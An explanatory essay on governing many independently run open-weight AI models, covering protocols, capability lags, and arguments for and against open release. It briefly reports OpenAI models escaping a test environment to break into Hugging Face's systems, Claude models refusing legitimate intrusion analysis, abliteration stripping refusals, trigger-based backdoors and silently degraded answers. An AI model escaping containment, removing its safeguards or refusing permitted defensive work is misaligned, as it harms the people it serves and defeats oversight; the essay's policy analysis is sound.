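# Governing many independently run open-weight AI models

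## What an ecosystem of independently run open-weight models is

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without an account with the company that trained it or a connection to its servers. In an ecosystem of independently run open-weight models, many separate parties each run their own copy, often after altering it. Their systems interact through shared protocols and markets but have no common owner.

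The models that could make up such an ecosystem are already widely distributed. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 2.04 billion downloads of the prominent open language models they track by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. They acknowledge that downloads are not the same as active use. Automated software fetches the same small models repeatedly, while a company may download a large model once and run it for its whole staff. However, they find that download counts correlate strongly with the other available usage data. The counts are therefore a fair guide to trends, but they don't show how many copies are running or where.

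### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's service or a company the developer has licensed. OpenAI's flagship GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are closed.

"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though many people use them interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks that an open-source AI system grant four freedoms: to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, observes that many firms grant only some of these freedoms and attach conditions, which critics call "open washing". If a developer publishes a model's weights but keeps the training data and code private, outsiders can run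 and alter the model but cannot fully study how it was made.

Licences vary too. The research institute Epoch AI sorts open-weight models into unrestricted, restricted-use and non-commercial. It classes DeepSeek-V3.2 as unrestricted and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as restricted-use. Lambert and Brand call "open-weight" the most precise term for what they measure, because they count any model whose weights are available for download, whatever its licence. The term also suits questions of control, because a licence can't stop a model from running for people who neither respect the licence nor fear a lawsuit.

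### A hospital and its supplier

Suppose a hospital wants to automate its buying of surgical gloves. Its technical staff go to a hub, a site that stores and distributes weights. The main one is Hugging Face. They download one of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which serves as their base model, meaning the released model from which others are made. Then they fine-tune it: they train it further on a smaller set of data, here the hospital's old orders and contracts, until it handles purchasing well. What they now have is a derivative, a model that someone has made by further training, merging or compressing a base model. (Merging combines the weights of several models. Compressing stores the weights less precisely so that they fit on a smaller machine.)

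The financial-technology firm Ramp and the accountancy EY are already tuning Nvidia's open models for financial documents, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Hugging Face tags each derivative on its site with its parent model, and Lambert and Brand use these tags to trace which models descend from which. But the hospital has no reason to upload a model tuned on its own contract history, so its derivative won't appear in any public list.

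The hospital is the operator, the organisation that runs a model and decides what it may do. It can run the model on its own machines or pay a host, a company such as Fireworks or Together that runs open-weight models for others on its own servers. The choice depends largely on the model's size. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters (roughly, weights), which are small enough for modest hardware. DeepSeek-R1, by comparison, has 671 billion.

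So far the hospital has a model that produces text. It becomes an agent when the staff connect it to tools that let it take actions, such as checking stock or placing an order. The supplier also has an agent, which runs on a derivative of Nvidia's Nemotron. A different team set it up with different instructions, and the supplier wants a higher price while the hospital wants a lower one.

### What the two protocols do

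The two agents need a way to reach their tools and a way to reach each other, and different protocols handle the two jobs.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The hospital puts a small program called an MCP server in front of its stock database and another in front of its budget system. Each server lists its tools by name and describes the inputs each one takes. The agent's software fetches the list and passes it to the model. When the model produces a request such as "look up the stock of size 7 gloves", the software sends it to the server, the server runs the query, and the software adds the answer to the model's input. The hospital controls which tools and data its agent can use by choosing which servers to connect.

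Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, connects one agent to another. The supplier publishes an "agent card", a short file that describes what its agent can do, where to reach it and how callers must prove their identity. The hospital's agent reads the card and opens a task requesting a quotation for 20,000 pairs of gloves within a month. The supplier's agent can mark the task as in progress or ask for more information, such as whether the hospital accepts two deliveries. It then returns the quotation as a document attached to the task. Neither side has to show the other its weights, instructions or tools. The exchange may never reveal which model the supplier's agent uses, and A2A works the same way if that model is closed.

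Both protocols specify the form of the exchange, but they don't assure the hospital that the gloves exist, that the price is fair, or that the supplier will honour its agent's offer.

### Loose coordination

The glove purchase is a small case of loose coordination, in which separately run agents work together through protocols, markets or shared norms without a common controller. The two agents reach a result that neither operator could reach alone, though no one has the power to instruct both of them.

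People confuse this kind of ecosystem with several similar-looking arrangements. One is a group of agents with a single controller. If the hospital ran separate agents for orders, stock and invoices, it could rewrite the instructions of all three in an afternoon. A large technology company running thousands of agents also controls them all.

A consortium that trains one model also differs from an ecosystem of independently run models. For example, researchers at many institutions coordinated closely on a shared plan to make BLOOM, a single model that Hugging Face and the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022. Twenty hospitals could likewise train a purchasing model together, but loose coordination would begin only if each hospital then ran its own copy and the hospitals' agents dealt with one another.

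Third, such an ecosystem can be confused with a group of customers who share one company's service. If the hospital and the supplier both rented the same closed model, they would still be two operators with separate instructions and opposed interests, but the developer could change the behaviour of both agents overnight or cut both off. Renting open-weight models from a common host is an intermediate case, because the host could stop both agents but either operator could run the same weights elsewhere.

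Models run by separate operators also may not differ much. By February 2026, 69% of new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's count were based on Qwen models.

### Who can see, change and stop what

The practical difference between open-weight and closed models is what each party can observe and control. The tables below follow the hospital's purchase, with the supplier as the other party.

**If the hospital uses an open-weight model**

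| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Public download counts; use of its own service, if it runs one | Later versions | Publication, before it happens; afterwards only its own service |
| Hub | Requests for the files | What it lists | Further downloads from its own site |
| Host, if the hospital uses one | Traffic through its servers | The version and precision it serves; any filters it adds | Its own service to the hospital, which can move the model elsewhere |
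| Operator (hospital) | Weights, prompts, answers and tool use | Weights, instructions, tools and safeguards | Its own agent, at any time |
| Counterpart (supplier) | The messages it receives | Its own messages and terms | Its own part in the deal |

**If the hospital uses a closed model**

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Traffic on its own service, within its contracts | The model and its safeguards, for every customer | One customer's access, or everyone's |
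| Hub | Nothing: it has no weights to distribute | Nothing | Nothing |
| Host, if licensed | Traffic through its servers | What its licence allows | Its own service to the hospital |
| Operator (hospital) | Its own prompts, answers and tool use | Instructions and tools; fine-tuning only where the developer offers it | Its own agent, at any time |
| Counterpart (supplier) | The messages it receives | Its own messages and terms | Its own part in the deal |

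The counterpart's row is the same in both tables. The hospital's choice of model changes nothing the supplier can observe, but it does change whom the supplier could complain to if the hospital's agent misbehaved. A closed model has a developer who can investigate and intervene, whereas with an open-weight model the supplier can usually complain only to the hospital.

To test GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded its weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers they controlled (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). They sent nothing to Z.ai's own service, so Z.ai could not see or interrupt the tests. A hospital or a criminal can run the model the same way. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most plainly malicious cyber requests, but warned that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can circumvent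 its safeguards, for instance by "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse.

A developer has the most control over a model before it publishes the weights. Z.ai released the weights of a later model, GLM-5.3, only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment in between. Until the weights came out, Kimi K3 was in effect a closed model that Moonshot could still change or withdraw for everyone.

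### How capable open-weight models are

The capability lag is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed models on a given measure. On broad measures, the best open-weight models of 2026 have lagged by roughly three to eight months. The estimates vary mostly because they use different measures.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged the leading models by four months on average, up from three months for the period between January 2023 and October 2025. The estimate uses an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. They recalculated the scores many times from resampled results and applied a generous standard, counting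 the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the leading model's, the lag rose to six months.

CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, is about eight months. In CAISI (2026), evaluators treated models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

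p*ᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI fitted these values to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and found DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Strictly speaking it compared Chinese models with American ones, but the leading American models are closed, so the result bears on the open-weight lag as well.

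Much of the difference between four months and eight comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model looked about as capable as American models that were only two months old.

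GLM-5.2 offers a cleaner comparison because two evaluators matched it to different models. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and matched it to the newer GPT-5.4, for a lag of 3.4 months. The ratio between these two lags is close to the one that the LessWrong forum post *how far behind are open models* reports more generally, which is that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI accepts that its own estimate of the gap is probably too low as well. It suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for public tests, and adds that closed developers do not always release their best models.

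Some tests may also overstate the lag. The LessWrong post points out that evaluators often test open-weight models through outside hosts, and a host that serves a model badly will make it look weaker than it is. This does not explain CAISI's longer lags, because CAISI ran both Chinese models itself and checked its set-up by reproducing some of the developers' published scores. However, in the GLM-5.2 assessment it tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards off, so it measured more capability than ordinary customers can always get. I think a lag of six to eight months is the safer assumption for most purposes.

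The newest general estimate, dated 3 December 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on another Artificial Analysis index. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag rises by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. A launch-day figure will therefore look better than an average over months, such as Epoch AI's. Raschka's figures may be at the low end because they rely on testing by Artificial Analysis, which gave GLM-5.2 the shorter of its two lags.

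Lags on single skills can be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven for cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives four to seven months for cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* raised the possibility in late November that Chinese models could slip to nine months behind, as the United States tightens access to chips and closed developers guard against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The article supports this forecast partly with Epoch AI's cyber figure, which it presents as if it covered models' general capabilities.

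A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were well over ten times as high. That difference may not matter to the hospital. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for, and buying gloves is easier than most of those. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models from a year earlier or less.

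### Four views of what to do

Some people favour many independently run models because they expect wide distribution to spread power and keep one company's failure from affecting everyone. Others would restrict the spread of the most capable weights because nobody can undo a release and competition pushes developers to keep releasing. A third group would test each model before release and decide whether to release it based on how much it adds to the harm people can already do. A fourth group would govern the interactions between agents, such as the hospital's and the supplier's, through rules on the protocols, markets and contracts they use.

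## The case for many independently run models

People who favour many independently run models want different things. Some want open weights, so that anyone can download a capable model. Some want many operators, so that hospitals, firms and governments each control the AI they use. Others worry mainly about how few organisations can train a leading model, and want many developers. One aim can be met without the others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are rival developers whose best models are closed, while many operators run derivatives of Qwen, which comes from one developer. Advocates often defend one aim with an argument that supports another.

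### The July 2026 open letter

The best-known statement of the case is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published on 24 July. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The letter appeared while the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models. Two days before its publication, the Little Tech Association, a startup group, had sent its own letter opposing restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

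The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that American leadership will depend more on how widely AI spreads through the economy than on any one leading model. They say open weights create competition in models, chips and cloud services, protect customers from dependence on one supplier, and let startups and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful extraction from closed models.

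They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The developer loses control once the weights are released, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also be breached or misused. They offer no measurements showing that defenders gain more than attackers do.

Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia sells chips, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that every additional model creates demand for them. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) suggests that Nvidia also has a defensive motive, because if many smaller firms train and run models, none will be big enough to design competing chips. Hugging Face runs the main hub for open-weight models. Palantir had just expanded a partnership with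 Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for US government agencies, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Microsoft sells access to both open and closed models. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation are non-profits, although the Linux Foundation takes dues from corporate members.

Commercial interest doesn't explain every signature. Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, yet they signed the letter within days. But signing required little of them. Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that neither joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched three days after the letter to develop shared security tools. Anthropic did not sign, and replied that it had never advocated a ban.

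Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, sees self-interest on all sides. Closed developers have valuations to protect, and academics, including him, need open models for their research. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence for the letter's claims, and each argument needs to be checked separately.

### Few owners and concentrated power

The argument about power rests on the prediction that most work will come to depend on AI, as it did on railways and electricity. Whoever controls access to such a resource can decide who uses it and on what terms. Only a few private companies can afford to train the leading models, and their managers' good intentions are not a sufficient check. If all of this is right, these companies will gain economic and political power that nobody chose to give them.

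Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, gives the example of an Anthropic policy that allowed the company to silently worsen some answers when a customer appeared to be using its model to train a competing one. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski is less troubled by the decision than by Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

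Konwinski rejects openness "at all costs" and proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies, philanthropists and governments would pool enough computing power and talent for researchers to work at the frontier without joining a closed laboratory. The plan is meant to create more developers as well as release more weights. Konwinski, a computer scientist, co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the July letter, so his interests overlap with the signatories'.

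Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety and has a post at OpenAI, argues in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) that "no one entity should be in charge" of AI, including a well-behaved AI itself. He credits the survival of American democracy to checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents. He admits that AI tends to concentrate power because systems improve by growing larger and more expensive, whereas personal computers spread power in the 1970s because they were small and cheap. However, he thinks laws and institutions can still determine who controls AI systems. The libertarian Cato Institute worries more about the state, and values open models partly because they make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information.

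The argument is weakest when it moves from using AI to making it. The forum post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), a response to Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, draws a comparison with solar panels, which small groups can own and trade but only large ones can manufacture. Open-weight models are similar. Once a developer releases a model, it can no longer decide who may use that model, but it still decides what to train next and whether to publish it. Qwen's popularity shows that open weights can be widely used even when there is considerable concentration among developers.

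### A single point of failure

Any provider can fail through an outage, a break-in, bankruptcy or a government order. A society that uses several providers is safer than one that depends on a single company, as long as the providers don't all fail together and customers can switch in time. The July letter warns that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) found the letter's concern about government limits reasonable after Anthropic's models were suspended in June.

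Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that an open-weight model can run on the device that uses it. A search-and-rescue drone with its own model keeps working when its connection to a data centre fails, and it doesn't have to wait for the data centre to respond to each observation.

If the host running a hospital's model goes offline, the hospital needs only another host. If the fault is in the base model, the hospital needs a model from a different developer. Changing hosts won't help, even if a thousand other operators run derivatives of the same base model. The risk of faults in the models themselves is therefore a reason to want many developers, rather than many operators.

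Supporters often cite Hugging Face's experience in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into its systems. (The Cato Institute's account mistakenly names Claude as the attacker.) Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Claude Fable, but both refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. The staff then used a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed, which helped them reconstruct the intrusion.

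Axios reports that "commercial closed frontier AI models" refused the job. But the two that Brookings names are both from Anthropic, and another closed provider might have accepted it. The episode is therefore clear evidence against depending on one company's rules, but weaker evidence against closed models in general. It also favours having a capable model on one's own machines before an emergency, because users might otherwise not learn of a supplier's refusal policy until they are under attack.

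### Cheap models for particular jobs

The hospital has years of purchasing records that no AI developer has seen, and buying gloves doesn't require a model with advanced mathematical ability. The case for specialised models generalises from situations like this one. It rests on the assumptions that most tasks need much less capability than the best models have, that operators understand their own tasks and hold the relevant data, and that adapting a small model costs less, including staff time, than paying frontier prices for every request. The signatories of the July letter would keep the most capable models for "genuine frontier problems" and use efficient, specialised ones everywhere else. Neither they nor Brookings estimated how much this would save.

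Buterin describes trying to rely on a small model in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*. He ran a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 on a laptop, where it produced about 90 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. It wrote a flashcard program and the game Snake on the first attempt, but gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km instead of 2,768 km. It repeatedly failed to write a cryptographic function in Vyper, a little-used programming language, so he eventually gave the problem to Claude, which solved it on the first attempt.

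Buterin concludes that local models already handle transcription, summarising, translation and proofreading well, but not much of his programming or intellectual work. His experience supports the claim that many routine tasks don't need a frontier model. We can learn little from it about specialisation, because he used a small general model and did not tune it on his own work.

Operators can also adapt the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools and instructions. Brookings argues that closed providers will build only a limited number of harnesses, while anyone can build one for an open-weight model. But outsiders can also pay for access to closed models and build harnesses around them. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly quotes Addy Osmani, who co-chairs one of his conferences, as saying that almost nobody he works with is altering weights, though they constantly rewrite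 their harnesses. O'Reilly considers open weights only a minimum requirement. He argues that a market stays open when people can easily swap one part for another, which protocols such as MCP make possible. But he also reports that the developer Drew Breunig chose the open-weight models GLM and Kimi because they follow instructions better inside a custom harness.

These points make a good case for letting operators choose and adapt their own systems, but a weaker one for open weights in particular, since a closed provider can also sell small models and offer fine-tuning. Open weights matter most when an operator wants a change that the developer doesn't offer or doesn't allow.

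### Inspection by outsiders

Supporters of open-source software have long argued that faults are found when many people can read the code. The signatories of the July letter extend this argument to AI, and Konwinski describes safety as "error correction", which needs many people who are free to challenge one another's assumptions. The argument holds only if access to the weights lets outsiders find faults they would otherwise miss, enough skilled people look for them, and the fixes reach the copies in use.

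CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2. Outsiders can also test a closed model's behaviour, but only through access the developer grants, and they usually can't examine its weights.

Arguments based on the openness of source code do not fully apply to open-weight models. A programmer can read source code line by line, but a model's weights have no plain-language meaning. Buterin lists backdoors among the dangers he tries to guard against. A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only after a particular trigger, so a tester who never supplies the trigger may not find it. Buterin also notes that almost all open models are "open-weights" and "not open-source".

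Flaws in open-weight models are also hard to repair. The developer can publish a corrected version, but operators have to install it, and anyone who has made a derivative may have to repeat their own tuning. The signatories concede that modified versions are hard to trace, so their argument from inspection is weaker too. Inspection is a reason to publish weights, but not for many parties to run them, since a thousand researchers could study a model that only one company operates.

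### Owning a model rather than renting it

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be the user's property. If AI becomes central to life, he thinks open weights could determine whether people enter that future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

The reasoning is that a provider can withdraw a rented model, raise its price or change its behaviour, perhaps without telling anyone, and that this will hurt people who have built their work around the model. For example, customers would have struggled to detect the Anthropic policy that Konwinski criticised. No developer can make such a change to a copy of the weights on the hospital's own disk. Anyone who holds a copy avoids all of these risks, as long as they can afford to run it and it remains good enough for the job.

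This protection has limits. An operator that pays a host relies on the host to serve the version it promised. Suitable hardware is expensive enough that Buterin advises people who can't afford it to share a machine with friends. An unchanging model doesn't improve, so its owner must eventually replace it or fall behind. Owning a copy also doesn't protect against a backdoor that the developer trained into it.

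Even so, the ownership argument supports open weights more directly than the other four do. Alexander is neutral on policy and doubts that open weights will last, but he grants that the other ways of avoiding serfdom are "fewer and harder".

### Decentralisation with defence

Buterin supports wide distribution on a condition that the July signatories don't impose. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) sets out his programme of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and preferring those that don't require giving more power to a central authority. His examples include air filtering, pocket devices that detect a new virus, and software mathematically proven to work as specified.

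He argues that decentralised societies do well when defence is easy, but that when attack is easier, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, and sooner or later someone offers protection and takes permanent control. Spreading powerful AI while neglecting defence could therefore lead to the concentration of power it was meant to prevent. He criticises advocates of "decentralized AI" for giving this risk too little attention.

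His own set-up applies the idea on a small scale. The program that connects his model to his email and Signal accounts lets the model read messages and write to him, but requires his confirmation before the model writes to anyone else. He recommends the same arrangement for cryptocurrency wallets, perhaps letting the model spend up to $100 a day without approval. He hopes that a person and a model will make different mistakes, so that requiring both to approve a risky action is safer than trusting either alone.

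Buterin would accept some central control. He prefers legal liability for harm, but if that proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies each signed a weekly authorisation. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience, though their forecast is calmer. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They argue that confining advanced AI to a few developers would concentrate the market and leave many applications exposed to the same model's weaknesses. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks happen, such as in email systems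 and software with known flaws. Their case depends heavily on their forecast, because society would have far less time to build those defences if AI became overwhelmingly powerful within a few years.

### What competing closed providers could not supply

Several closed providers in real competition would achieve some of what supporters want, including many operators, because a hospital that rents a closed model still decides what its agent may do.

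| Aim | What competing closed providers would supply | What they would not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading power | Rival prices and rules, with no single company in charge | Influence for people outside the few companies that can afford to train leading models |
| Avoiding a single point of failure | Another service when one fails | A model that works offline, or after a government has restricted all the providers |
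| Fitting models to tasks | Small models, custom harnesses and some fine-tuning | Changes that no developer offers or permits |
| Outside inspection | Tests on the developer's terms | Study of the weights without permission |
| Ownership | The freedom to leave | The freedom to keep using the same model unchanged |

Whether concerns about power support having many independently run models depends on the concern. Barak writes that no party should have "a monopoly on intelligence", a condition that five evenly matched companies with closed models would literally meet. Konwinski objects to a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need a company's consent, and his objection would apply however many companies there were.

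Closed developers could narrow some of the remaining gaps by promising in a contract to keep a version available for ten years, or by licensing a copy for the hospital's own servers. A large hospital group might be able to negotiate such terms, but a small clinic probably could not. Either customer would have to go to court if the developer broke its promise. A clinic that has downloaded the weights can keep the model running without the developer's cooperation.

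## The case against: release cannot be undone and competition has no brake

The clinic can keep its model because nobody can take the copy away, but the same is true of criminals and of operators who have set up their copies badly. People who would restrict the most capable weights argue that a mistaken release is permanent, that safety comes to depend on the least careful operator, and that competition pushes operators to give their agents more autonomy than any of them wants. Only the first argument is specific to open weights. The other two also apply when many operators rent closed models, although the developer of a closed model can still change it for all of them.

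### Mistakes that nobody can recall

If an open-weight model turns out to help with something dangerous, its developer can take down the files and publish a safer version. But people who downloaded the first version can keep using it, and those who want the dangerous ability have the least reason to switch.

Releasing a dangerous model is therefore a worse error than holding back a safe one. If a developer holds back a safe model for six months, the world loses six months of use but the developer can still release it, whereas a developer cannot take back a dangerous model after releasing it. Waiting can be the better choice even when the model is probably safe, because it keeps both options open while testers learn more.

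Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give an older example of an irreversible release. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting, expecting so few to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

However, a model that cannot be recalled does not always stay dangerous. Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, compares a future in which one AI controls everything with one in which many AIs have roughly equal power. If a single all-powerful AI has the wrong aims, people get no second attempt. With many AIs, he argues, better systems will soon supersede a faulty one, and people can learn from the failure. He doubts that the safety researchers of 2015 could have made GPT-4 behave well without first seeing its predecessors.

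Millidge's reply works for a poor purchasing model, which stops mattering once the hospital replaces it. It works less well for a model that helps someone make a pathogen, since that model stays dangerous until the world has a defence, even if better models exist. The irreversibility argument is therefore stronger the longer defences take to arrive. Keeping weights closed doesn't remove the problem entirely, because nobody can recall stolen weights either.

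### The least careful operator

Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the same open-weight purchasing model, and each has a rule that a person must approve large orders. Let *p* be the chance that a given hospital drops this safeguard during the year. The chance that it keeps the safeguard is 1 − *p*. If the hospitals decide independently, the chance that all *n* of them keep it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one drops it is

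P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though each hospital is 99.9% reliable. With 100 hospitals the chance is about 10%, and with 10,000 a lapse is almost certain.

Suppose instead that one closed developer enforces the same rule for all 1,000 hospitals and is as reliable as each of them. The chance of any lapse falls to 0.1%, but a lapse would remove the safeguard everywhere at once. The expected number of unprotected hospitals is one in both cases. Central control is safer if the first lapse does most of the damage, but more dangerous if a thousand simultaneous lapses would be far worse than a thousand separate ones.

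The formula assumes that operators are independent and trying to be careful, but some are not trying. An operator who deliberately removes a model's safeguards, for instance by abliteration, has a *p* of 1. The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”...* (2025) predicts more experiments like ChaosGPT, an agent whose user had told it to destroy humanity.

### The unilateralist's curse

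Good intentions don't solve the problem. Bostrom and his co-authors illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse with several agents who each want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. Each agent estimates the value of the step and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, so the most optimistic agent decides for the whole group.

For example, suppose five developers have similar models, and releasing any one of them would do harm scored as −1. Each developer's estimate varies around that value with a standard deviation of 1, so each has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. Putting *p* = 0.16 and *n* = 5 into the formula gives a 58% chance that at least one developer publishes, which is enough to cause the harm even if the others hold back.

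Something like this happened with the hydrogen bomb. Probably only four governments knew how it worked until the late 1970s, when staff at *The Progressive* magazine pieced together the mechanism and published it. They believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this position share their evidence, defer to a vote or an institution, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In one version of their model, the only agent able to act should proceed if it estimates any benefit above zero, but if four agents could each act alone, each should wait for an estimate above 1. Deferring to national law may only recreate the problem among countries, because the country with the most favourable view of release is the most likely to allow it.

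They concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post written in reply, adds the examples of the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis and the abolitionist Harriet Tubman, and argues that society already punishes dissent heavily. But its author accepts that weapons technology needs particular caution.

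A more relevant objection for AI, from a commenter on that post, is that the model assumes everyone is acting for the common good. AI companies also release weights to win customers or weaken rivals. The curse shows that a harmful release could happen without selfishness, but we can't use it to estimate how often commercial motives would produce one.

### One operator who finds a fault

By the same formula, having many operators makes it more likely that someone finds a fault. If each of 1,000 hospitals has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular fault in the model, the chance that at least one finds it is also 63%. Which effect matters more depends on how far the harm from one lapse can spread and how many copies a fix can reach.

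Suppose one hospital discovers that an oddly worded invoice can trick the model into approving a false payment. It reports the fault, the developer publishes a correction, and 950 of the 1,000 hospitals install it. If each hospital bears only its own losses, the correction prevents about 95% of the damage. Having more operators makes everyone safer here, as long as the one that finds the fault reports it and the others install the correction.

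But if the fault lets anyone with a copy attack outside organisations on a large scale, 50 uncorrected copies may do nearly as much damage as 1,000, and an attacker won't install the correction. For harm of this kind, adding operators raises the risk faster than it raises the protection.

Millidge accepts that a single rogue AI could do immense damage if attack is much easier than defence. If the two are about equally hard, he expects well-behaved AIs to contain it, much as societies contain criminals without eliminating crime. We can't work out from the formula which situation we are in. The evidence on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers is also different for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

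### More autonomy than anyone wants

The third argument holds even if no operator is careless. Suppose two glove suppliers, A and B, compete for hospital business worth $8 million a year. Each can have a person check every deal its agent makes, or let the agent close deals alone. Checking costs $1 million a year. An unchecked agent answers faster, but its mistakes cost its owner $2 million. If the suppliers make the same choice, they split the business equally. If only one lets its agent close deals alone, it wins $6 million and its rival gets $2 million.

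| Yearly result, in $ million | B checks | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A delegates** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

A earns more by delegating whether B checks ($4 million rather than $3 million) or delegates ($2 million rather than $1 million). B faces the same choice, so both agents delegate, and neither disobeys its owner. Each earns $2 million, but would have earned $3 million if both had checked.

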